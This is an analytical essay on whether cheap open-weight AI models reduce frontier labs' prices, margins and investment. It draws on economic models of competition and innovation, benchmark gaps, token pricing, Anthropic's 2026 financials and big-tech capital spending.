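Competition encourages innovation when it reduces a company's current profit by more than it reduces the profit the company would make after innovating. In Taylor's model, an open release can never do this because it lowers the price of the new AI model by at least as much as the price of the old one. The new model's price can fall by more because the old model's price cannot fall below zero.

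Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model in which competition can either increase or reduce research. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a firm that is a step ahead earns $10 million a year and its follower earns nothing. When the firms are level, each earns $4 million if they compete gently and $1 million if they compete fiercely. Fierce competition raises the reward for pulling ahead from $6 million to $9 million, so level firms do more research. But it cuts the follower's reward for catching up from $4 million to $1 million, so followers do less research.

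When competition is weak, firms with equal technology have little incentive to innovate and firms that are behind have a strong incentive to catch up, so firms spend most of their time level. More competition then speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm is a step ahead most of the time, and more competition mainly discourages the firms that are behind. Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U.

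OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are roughly level, so cheap open models could encourage them to innovate, but only if those models reduce the winner's profit by less than they reduce the profits of companies that stay level. The example assumes that the leader still earns $10 million. If a free model also reduced that to $6 million, the reward for pulling ahead of a fierce competitor would be $5 million, less than the $6 million under gentle competition.

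The model also includes a rate of copying, which is how fast a follower catches up without doing any research. Aghion and colleagues were mainly interested in the degree of competition, but their formulas also show what happens when copying gets faster. In the table below, a leader earns 0.5 and firms that are level earn 0.1 each. These values are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

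| Copying rate | Research effort of each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Rate of advance at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 62% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 84% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 92% | 0.24 |

Faster copying always makes firms that are level with each other try less hard, because a lead does not last as long. A little copying still speeds up the frontier, because it brings firms level more often and the frontier moves faster when they are level. With a lot of copying, the loss of effort outweighs that gain.

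The benefit of copying depends on an assumption that fits AI badly. Aghion and colleagues assume that a firm can never get more than one step ahead, so in their model a leader does no research until the follower catches up. Frontier companies keep training new models while they lead, perhaps because a rival is never far behind. If they would do this even without being copied, copying adds little incentive and mainly lowers the reward for building the next model.

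### Evidence for the inverted U

Aghion and colleagues tested their prediction on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cited often. They measured competition by the average profit margin in an industry after subtracting the cost of capital, with lower margins indicating more competition. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%. The pattern held when they used privatizations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's competition authority to isolate changes in competition that innovation had not caused.

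When they used research spending instead of patents, they found the same shape, but the result was not statistically significant, partly because few British firms had to report their research spending before 1990. Research spending is closer than patents to what the slowdown argument is about.

It is also hard to say where AI companies would sit on the curve. Anthropic's operating margin fell from about 8% in the second quarter of 2026 to about −3% in the third. Even before subtracting the cost of capital, that drop would move the company from one side of the peak to the other within three months. A company that spends most of its revenue on research and computing can have a low margin without facing unusually fierce competition.

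Later studies disagree about whether the relationship between competition and innovation is an inverted U. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen cite supporting evidence from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France. But Hashmi found that more competition was associated with less innovation in American data, and Beneito and colleagues found the opposite in Spain, where they think the threat of going out of business pushed weaker firms to innovate. Correa found a positive relationship before 1982 and none afterwards, and attributed the original result to a badly specified model. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalyzed the data and found that the inverted U held up, but he had major concerns about using patents to measure innovation. The result is also sensitive to the assumption that every industry has the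 same curve.

Studies of single industries also have mixed results. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Goettler and Gordon estimated that the chipmaker Intel would have innovated about 4% more without its rival AMD, although consumers were better off with both because prices were lower. Igami and Uetake found that innovation in hard disks increased as the number of manufacturers rose from one to three, with no clear pattern after that.

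Evidence also conflicts on whether high profits pay for research. Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up AT&T, the telephone monopoly that owned Bell Labs, which weakens Bell Labs as a precedent for the view that AI needs monopoly profits. But Kang studied every prosecuted American cartel and found more innovation while the cartels operated, which he attributes to their having more money to invest. The cartels are a better precedent than Bell Labs for Lambert's worry about lost profits.

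Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation has held up reasonably well, and that on average more competition is associated with more innovation. This is a reason for caution about assuming that any drop in profits will slow AI down. But most of this research concerns competitors that all have to recover what they spend. Studies of import competition and of drugs that lose their exclusivity, discussed later, examine situations closer to a sudden collapse in prices.

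### If the closed company chooses how good to be

Taylor's company can only accept or reject a given upgrade. In *Navigating the Deployment Dilemma and Innovation Paradox* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a closed developer chooses its model's quality and price. Another business then builds a product on either the closed model or an open one that it runs on its own hardware. Demand for the product is (a − bp) times its quality, where p is its price, a is the size of the market and b is how sensitive customers are to price. Doubling the product's quality therefore doubles its sales at the same price.

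A closed developer's incentive to improve its model depends on how closely the open model's quality follows its own. If the open model is always 90% as good, every improvement the developer pays for improves the free alternative almost as much, so the developer gains little advantage. Wu and colleagues find that in this case the developer tends to build a worse model than it would without open competition, and cuts its price to keep its customer. If the open model is much further behind, the developer may build a better model instead.

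If open developers make progress independently, the closed company cannot slow them down by slowing its own progress, so it may improve its model as well as cut its price. But once the open model is good enough, the closed company can no longer make a profit and leaves the market. Technology can then end up less advanced than it would have been without open competition.

Real open developers fall somewhere between depending on closed models and being independent of them, because distillation makes them more dependent while original research, such as Moonshot's, makes them less so. The prediction that a closed company would deliberately build a worse model is hard to apply to AI today, because the economic model includes only one closed company. If OpenAI held back, it would lose customers to Anthropic and Google. The prediction of lower prices is much easier to believe, and it is the first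 step in the argument that cheap open models would slow frontier investment.

### Why a developer would publish its model

The economic models above assume that someone publishes a good open model. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) use game theory to study who would. Each company or country in their AI race tries to maximize its own progress minus that of its best rival. Publishing a model brings outside improvements and a reputation that attracts researchers, but it also lets rivals learn from the model.

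Suppose the leader has 100 points of progress and the follower has 80. If the follower publishes, it gains 5 points and the leader learns enough to gain 2. The gap shrinks from 20 to 17, so the follower publishes. If the leader published, it might also gain 5 points, but the follower might gain 12, which would cut the lead to 13. The leader therefore keeps its model closed. More generally, a team publishes if doing so helps it more than it helps its best rival, taking everyone else's choices as given.

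Mladenovic and colleagues infer that teams far behind have the most reason to publish, since the leaders have little to learn from them. This fits the behavior of DeepSeek and Moonshot, although a shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to let others run their models. If teams can publish part of their work, such as the weights without the training data, the game always has a stable outcome, in which no team wants to change its decision. If they must publish everything or nothing, finding out whether there is a stable outcome in which any team publishes is easy for a handful of teams but can take an impractical amount of computation for many.

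The game cannot test the slowdown argument because it fixes in advance how much progress each team makes on its own, and no team sets a price or decides how much to invest. When the follower in the example publishes, the leader simply moves from 100 points to 102.

Suppose instead that the free model also reduces the leader's revenue, and that the leader does 6 points less research as a result. The leader ends up with 96 points and the follower with 85, so the gap shrinks to 11. The frontier is less advanced than it would have been, but the follower has an even better reason to publish, because a developer that cares mainly about its relative position can benefit from slowing the leader down.

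That reason would disappear if the follower took the lead. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), which models a single firm's choice, also finds that a larger quality lead over open alternatives favors keeping a model closed. An open developer that got well ahead of its open rivals might therefore stop publishing its best models, and frontier companies would then be competing with another closed developer instead of a free model.

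## Whether open models have cut the frontier companies' prices and margins

The slowdown argument starts with the claims that open models stay close behind the frontier, that buyers switch to them or could, and that frontier companies' margins fall as a result. Anthropic's October 2026 share filing, updated a week later, makes the claim about margins much easier to check than it was when Kimi K3 came out.

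### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests of AI ability, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a gap of three months and 7 points. The gap has widened, as Ball and Lambert expected, but one good release can reverse a change that small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 5 points on September 1, seven weeks after Moonshot announced K3.

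Tests of particular skills often show a longer gap. In Epoch AI's cybersecurity tests, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the frontier in October, according to *Open-weight models*. In a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

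Estimates of the gap between open and frontier models differ partly because some tests are public. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on the nine public ones and eight to ten months on the eight whose questions are private. Developers can train on public questions or very similar material, and open developers may gain more from this. A customer's own work is more like a private test, because no developer has seen it in advance.

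How far open models appear to lag also depends on how the lag is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index when Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, scored 60.

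Measuring the gap only on the day an open model comes out also understates it. If an open model is four months behind at release and the next one arrives six months later, the old one is ten months behind by then, and the average gap over the period is seven months.

The hypothetical company with the $1 billion training run would come out $200 million ahead if the free rival model was released after four months, and $1.4 billion ahead if it was released after eight.

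The gap also depends on the type of work. According to Mozilla's figures, K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line tasks, nearly level with the 88.8 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Most of the comparisons come from the developers, so K3 may be somewhat further behind than the scores indicate.

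It is unclear whether the gap is narrowing. Mozilla also used data from METR, a research organization that estimates the length of tasks an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On Epoch's index, however, the gap had widened slightly by May, and neither trend covers enough time to support a forecast.

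### Prices per token and per task

K3 is not especially cheap compared with closed models. The table gives list prices per million tokens. The last column is based on a mix of 90% input and 10% output tokens, which Tunguz (2026) uses to compare prices.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $2.80 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 | $15 | $4.20 |
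| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 | $5.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 | $30 | $7.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | $10 | $50 | $14.00 |

The Claude prices come from Sacra's *Anthropic*. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells for faster and cheaper work, costs a third less per token than K3, while Fable 5.1 costs more than three times as much.

Even K3's discount against Sol shrinks to about 10% when the price is measured per completed task instead of per token. This implies that K3 used roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens per task as Sol, ignoring any discounts for reused input.

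In July, Tunguz found that the median open frontier model cost about 15% less per token than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost roughly 90% less. A business that only needs to sort emails or summarize calls can save far more by switching than one that wants the best available coding model.

Open models' prices can also rise. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Anyone with chips can host DeepSeek's models and undercut it, so the increase would be hard to sustain if chips were plentiful. This fits Thompson's view that scarce chips are keeping the price of all AI up.

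### Old capabilities get cheaper, but the best model may not

Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, now costs about a sixtieth of what that level of ability cost 45 months earlier. The price has therefore fallen by about two-thirds a year on average.

The price per token of the best model has hardly changed. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023, and Anthropic now charges $50 for Fable 5.1. A typical task probably costs more than it did in 2023, because newer models often work through a problem at length before answering.

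During 2026, Anthropic cut the price of Opus but also introduced a more expensive model. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than the $25 charged for Opus 4.6, and is presumably a better model. Fable, which Anthropic added above Opus, costs twice as much as Opus 4.6. Customers can now get last winter's quality for less, but may pay twice as much if they always want the best model.

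A developer expects an old model to lose most of its value, just as a carmaker expects used cars to sell for less than new ones, so the sixtyfold fall does not show that frontier models have become a bad investment. The slowdown argument holds only if the next model earns less over its lifetime, either because it sells for less when new or because its price falls sooner.

PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) points out that a price cut lowers gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the chips offsets it. The size of the effect also depends on the starting margin. Suppose a company cuts its price from $25 to $20 and its serving cost stays the same. If its gross margin was 85%, it falls to 81%, and the company loses about a quarter of its gross profit on each token. If the margin was 40%, it falls to 25%, and the company loses half.

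### Why open models have more of the tokens than of the money

In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter, measured by tokens, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Google's requests had tripled since the previous September, but DeepSeek's had grown 12.6-fold.

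Open models' share of tokens is a poor guide to their share of revenue, because their prices can be much lower than those of closed models. Chizhik cited a 61% share of tokens for Chinese models in the spring. If open models had that share and charged $1.15 per million tokens, the output price of MiniMax M2.5, while closed models charged $25, the output price of Opus 4.6, open models would receive less than 7% of spending. At K3's price of $15 and Sol's price of $30, they would receive 44%.

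OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, since large companies often buy directly from a developer or through their cloud provider. Claude Opus 5 ranked only ninth by tokens on OpenRouter in one week of August, though Anthropic's revenue that quarter was a record $17.0 billion. But OpenRouter also doesn't count usage by companies that run open models on their own chips.

Surveys of business spending suggest that the closed companies are doing well. In November 2025, the venture firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make spending decisions at American companies. It estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, up from 12% in 2023. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which reports the survey, notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The survey also predates K3 by more than half a year.

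Open models may have hurt closed companies more than their small share of spending suggests. If a customer moves $100 of work to an open model that costs a tenth as much, the closed company loses $100 in revenue, but spending on open models rises by only $10. If the customer stays because the closed company cuts its price, the company earns less for the same work, and spending on open models doesn't rise at all.

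It is easier to show that customers could credibly threaten to leave. In a 2026 survey, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 71% of developers used closed models and 79% used open ones. Half used both, so about 70% of those using closed models already had some experience with open ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also reports that open models end up in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. It attributes this gap to poor tools for running open models, not to the quality of the models.

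Some customers are unhappy about their bills. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the household appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and said some open models were just as good. PitchBook's analysts were less worried, arguing in *Anthropic* (2026) that open models can match a benchmark score without replacing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which customers have built into how they test and release software.

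Anthropic's existing customers have so far greatly increased their spending. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year had risen from 950 to more than 11,900. Much of this growth came before K3, so it is better evidence about the earlier, weaker open models. K3 may have slowed Anthropic's growth but did not stop it. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue, the current rate of sales projected over a full year, grew from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

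### Anthropic's margins rose, then slipped

Anthropic's finances improved sharply in the first half of 2026 and worsened somewhat in the third quarter. The first-quarter computing and operating figures below are calculated from totals the company reported for longer periods.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
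| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. Even after the third-quarter decline, this ratio was about two and a half times as high as it had been nine months earlier.

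The gross margin rose too, though it is harder to say by how much. Serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Kahn. That is a gross margin of about 85%, and Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* draws the same figure from the filing. Outside estimates had been lower. PitchBook estimated 44% before the filing, and SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, had put the margin on inference above 70%, up from 38%, according to Galileo Research (2026).

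A company has some freedom in how it divides its chips between serving customers and research, and that could inflate the 85%. But the total computing bill limits how inflated the figure can be. If Anthropic had used every chip it paid for to serve customers, its gross margin after computing costs would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Even the 42%, which is unrealistically pessimistic, is slightly above the 40% that Epoch's estimates implied for 2025. Anthropic's margin on inference therefore very probably rose over the year in which open models came to dominate OpenRouter.

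Open models might still have kept Anthropic's margin from rising further. Between the second and third quarters, the company lost about $600 million of revenue to lower prices on new model versions and to discounts in customers' contracts, which Nolan reads as a hint of competitive pressure. That is 3.4% of what its revenue would have been with the same usage at the old prices. Kahn adds that Anthropic charges businesses less per token if they commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. It therefore gave up some of the $600 million in exchange for more predictable income.

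The price cuts explain little of the slowdown in percentage terms. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and without the cuts it would have fallen to about 52%. The cuts look more important in dollars. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so the cuts could account for $0.6 billion of the $1.4 billion difference, unless similar cuts had already held back the second quarter. But lower prices may also have brought in some usage that Anthropic would not otherwise have had.

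Anthropic blamed its operating loss primarily on expensive short-term computing power and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, as quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Excluding such donations and pay in shares, the operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. The spending on short-term computing power is a sign that Anthropic had more demand than its chips could serve, which is the opposite of what one would expect if customers were leaving for free models.

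Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly why its growth slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls this the biggest open question about the company's finances and says demand for Claude Code and its other products may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz mostly blames the models, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. K3 came out at the start of the same quarter and may have contributed, but his explanation would account for the slowdown without it.

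Anthropic warns investors that it might have to reduce its token prices. With an 85% gross margin, it could cut them substantially and still make money on each token, but it would have much more trouble paying for research and for the computing power it has already ordered.

### OpenAI's margins are harder to see

OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, and its large loss in 2025 does not show how much it made on inference. Galileo Research, citing financial documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained, reports that OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on training in 2028 and not to have positive free cash flow until after 2030. Excluding training costs, both OpenAI and Anthropic were close to an operating profit.

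These figures are second-hand, predate K3, and fit either side of the argument. OpenAI may be losing money because it cannot charge enough, or because it has chosen to spend far more on training than its current sales can support. A fall in its gross margin after a strong open release would be much better evidence of pressure from open models than its overall loss is.

Anthropic may also be unusually strong. In July, SemiAnalysis praised its pricing power and margins and described OpenAI as an unfocused competitor that was burning money. If open models hurt the weaker frontier companies first, the damage would appear in Anthropic's accounts last.

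### Open models or closed rivals?

In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its leading reasoning model, by 80%, from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. This was one of the largest price cuts of recent years. DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, that January and charged about $2.19, yet OpenAI launched o3 in April at 18 times that price. The June cut took o3 just below the $10 that Google was charging for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If R1 had been the main pressure on o3's price, OpenAI would probably have launched it at a lower price, and would have had reason to cut further.

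OpenAI also said it had made o3 cheaper to serve, so its margin may have fallen far less than its price. R1 may have had an indirect effect, for instance by encouraging Google to keep Gemini cheap, but o3 still doesn't seem to be a case of a closed model being forced down to the price of a free one.

It is also unclear how much of the pressure on prices in 2026 comes from open models rather than closed competitors. An Anthropic customer paying $1.80 per task for Opus 4.8 could have saved 48% by switching to Moonshot's K3. Switching to OpenAI's Sol would have saved 42%, with a somewhat better model and no need to find a new kind of host. For that customer, K3 would have saved only six percentage points more than Sol. Sacra reports that OpenAI has been cutting its prices aggressively to win developers, which would put pressure on Anthropic even without K3.

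Some customers leave for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Quarterly revenue figures don't distinguish these customers from those who leave for a cheaper model, open or closed.

Open models probably matter more for work that does not need the best model. DeepSeek V4 Flash sells at a 90% discount, and a price cut the size of Anthropic's recent one would barely reduce that saving. Open models also let customers build their own substitutes. Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which reduces its dependence on Claude. American hosts such as Fireworks now run K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, so businesses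 that refuse to send data to China can use it too.

If the pressure on prices came mainly from open models, prices should fall most for the work those models do well, and soon after strong open releases. If it came mainly from closed rivals, prices should fall after OpenAI, Google or Anthropic releases a model or cuts its own prices. The o3 cut fits the second pattern. Anthropic's 2026 price list fits either, because open and closed competitors are both strong in the middle of the market, where Opus got cheaper, and weaker at the top, where Fable still sells for $50.

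## Whether investment fell when cheap open models appeared

If cheap open models slow frontier investment, some sign of it might have appeared after the three biggest price shocks so far: China's price war of May 2024, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Comparing investment before and after each shock gives only a rough test, because other things changed at the same time. The comparisons are better at detecting a collapse in investment than a modest loss.

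### China's price war, May 2024

DeepSeek started the price war by selling access to its new open-weight model for about a hundredth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. According to *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site ifeng, ByteDance then advertised its Doubao model as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm, Alibaba cut prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free, all within about two weeks.

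These big companies could lose money on models because the models attracted customers to their cloud businesses. Serving a model cost startups more than the big companies charged, so a startup that matched those prices lost money on every sale and had no cloud business to make up the loss.

In January 2025, 01.AI, a startup run by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business. 心怡 blames the price war, which is plausible, but the decision came eight months after the price cuts, and by then 01.AI had other reasons to stop. Training runs were getting more expensive, American export rules made the best chips hard to buy in China, and some of its rivals were much richer. Lower prices may only have brought the decision forward.

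01.AI is also just one company. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no cloud business either, and both went on to train much larger models. A wealthy hedge fund backed DeepSeek, and investors kept funding Moonshot.

The price war pushed prices lower than open weights alone could have kept them, because a host with no other income cannot sell below the cost of inference for long. Baidu could, and its main models were closed at the time. So 01.AI's withdrawal may have had more to do with rich competitors subsidizing their models than with open weights.

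Prices later recovered somewhat. By August 2025, more than 70% of 17 Chinese developers were raising their prices, according to a count by 智东西 that 心怡 cites. DeepSeek had by then raised its output price by 50%. In February 2026, Zhipu (Z.ai) raised its prices by 67% to 100% when it released GLM-5. Assuming in mid-2024 that Chinese prices would stay near zero would therefore have been too pessimistic, although the recovery came too late for any startup that had already run out of money.

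### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history at the time. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had estimated that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

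Ji and Pedone recall in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that investors feared developers would need less computing power. The slowdown argument rests on a different fear, that frontier companies would earn less. If good models take fewer chips to build, Nvidia may sell fewer chips, but OpenAI can build its next model for less. Nvidia's loss is therefore weak evidence that investors expected frontier companies to earn less.

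Meta, Google and Amazon went on to spend more than they had planned. Three days before Nvidia's share price fell, Meta forecast capital expenditure of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. In the two weeks after the fall, Google forecast $75 billion, well above what analysts had expected, and Amazon forecast about $100 billion. Together the three companies planned to spend $235 billion to $240 billion and spent about $294 billion, almost a quarter more.

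The table gives capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from the companies' accounts, and Fitzgerald collected the 2026 forecasts in October. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its calendar-year figures are sums of its quarterly ones.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 131 | 220 |
| Google | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
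| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 154 | 250 | 412 | 720–740 |

Spending growth rose slightly from about 62% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, the year R1 was released, and is forecast to exceed 75% in 2026.

Investors did not become warier of frontier companies either. At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round at a $300 billion valuation, nearly twice its valuation in October 2024. By Nathan Lambert's account, a strong open model should have made investors value OpenAI less. If it did, something else outweighed that effect.

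### Kimi K3, July 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1.4% on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3. Technology shares were already falling, so K3 probably caused only part of the drop.

This time, at least one market researcher, Steve Hou of Silicon Data, described the mechanism behind the slowdown argument. He told Ji and Pedone that open models were catching up and would put pressure on frontier companies' prices. He thought K3 could do more damage than R1 because companies had built much more since R1. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also raised doubts about how long American developers could charge top prices.

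The four companies in the table have barely changed their spending plans since. In January 2026 they expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by July they expected to spend $720 billion to $745 billion. In October the top of the range fell by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by that amount because other companies delivered data center capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier.

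None of this tests K3's effect very well. The July forecasts came too soon after the release for companies to rethink a year of construction, and by October the year was nearly over. The companies' plans for 2027 are more useful. In October, when Google and Amazon had had three months to consider K3, Google told investors that it still expected capital expenditure to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more".

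### Anthropic's share sale

Google and Amazon earn money in many ways, so Anthropic is a better test of whether investors will still pay for frontier models. Anthropic originally planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to a report linked in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders would instead sell 980 million at $83. The company sold 956 million of those shares and received about $79.4 billion before fees.

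At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026), so it had to sell only about 5% of itself to raise the money. The shares opened 34% higher when trading began the next day (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which implies a value of about $2 trillion. At that price, Anthropic could have raised the same amount by selling about 4%.

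Investors bought the shares even though they also had reasons for caution unrelated to K3. Ortutay mentions the removal of Nvidia's chief executive, fears of an AI bubble, growing public hostility to AI and the prospect of stricter regulation by a Democratic-led Congress.

This sale would probably have gone worse if K3 had badly damaged investors' confidence in frontier companies. But the shares might have sold for even more without K3. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about twelvefold in a year, which could have outweighed considerable worry about future prices. K3 may have hurt OpenAI more, but OpenAI has not gone public, so it has no stock market price yet.

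The next table compares what Anthropic has raised with what it has promised to spend. The figures for money raised up to June come from Parekh, and those for commitments come from EconoTimes.

| Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised from its founding to June 2026 | $141.1 billion |
| Financing in the first half of 2026 | $110.8 billion |
| Sale of new shares in November 2026 | $79.4 billion |
| Payments due from October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
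| Payments due from October 2026 to December 2030 | $451.6 billion |
| All commitments, up to 2045 | $900.9 billion |

Anthropic raised most of its money in the six months before K3. The November sale brought in less than those six months did, but this does not show that investment declined. Anthropic had less need for money after just collecting $110.8 billion, and companies raise money in large, irregular amounts.

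The commitments show more about how Anthropic itself reacted. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $40 billion, and it owes $70.7 billion for the following 12 months, almost 80% more. Many of these contracts date from before July 2026, but the company was still adding to them in the autumn. By Rijo's figures, its commitment to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later. Its total commitments rose by another $5.5 billion in the following week's amendment.

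Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company bases its commitments on a pessimistic forecast, in which revenue growth is near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. If it still does this, its recent contracts suggest that even this forecast includes a lot of growth, and the forecast may prove too optimistic.

### Why rising spending does not settle the matter

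The slowdown argument is that companies invest less than they would if there were no strong open models. Suppose the four large technology companies would have spent $820 billion in 2026 without such models, but instead spend $730 billion. Open models would then have reduced investment by $90 billion, or 11%, in a year when spending still rose by 77%. Nobody can observe the $820 billion or infer it from the table of yearly spending.

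AI was improving quickly throughout these years, and demand for it was growing, so any harm from open models would have shown up as slower growth in investment rather than a fall. The growth rates do not show a slowdown, but they might have been higher without these models.

Shortages can also hide a drop in how much companies want to invest. Suppose a company wants to spend $200 billion on data centers, but its suppliers can deliver only $170 billion worth. If a free model makes the company more pessimistic and it cuts its plan to $180 billion, it will still spend $170 billion. Microsoft seems to be in this position, since late deliveries limited its spending. The effect of K3 could then stay hidden until suppliers caught up.

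Long contracts also delay any response. With Anthropic's usual lead time of 12 to 18 months, any caution after K3 would probably start to show in its bills between mid-2027 and early 2028. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and similar obligations, so it could not quickly cut its spending to 2024 levels.

This excuse is weaker for R1. Contracts that companies signed after January 2025 had mostly taken effect by the summer of 2026, when spending was growing faster than ever. R1 may still have done serious damage that was hidden by other good news about AI, but that is a much stronger claim in December 2026 than it was in the spring of 2025.

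Comparing companies can help test whether open models discourage investment, which comparing years cannot do. If open models discourage investment by lowering the price of AI, companies that earn most of their income from selling models should hold back on investment more than companies with other income. The Chinese case is consistent with this, since 01.AI stopped training large models while Alibaba continued.

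In the United States, the pattern so far is the opposite. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. The four large technology companies have not doubled their capital expenditure in any of these years. Fast growth is easier for Anthropic and OpenAI because they started from a much lower base (Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023). Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with cheap open models having had a large effect on the two most exposed companies.

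### How much of the money goes to training

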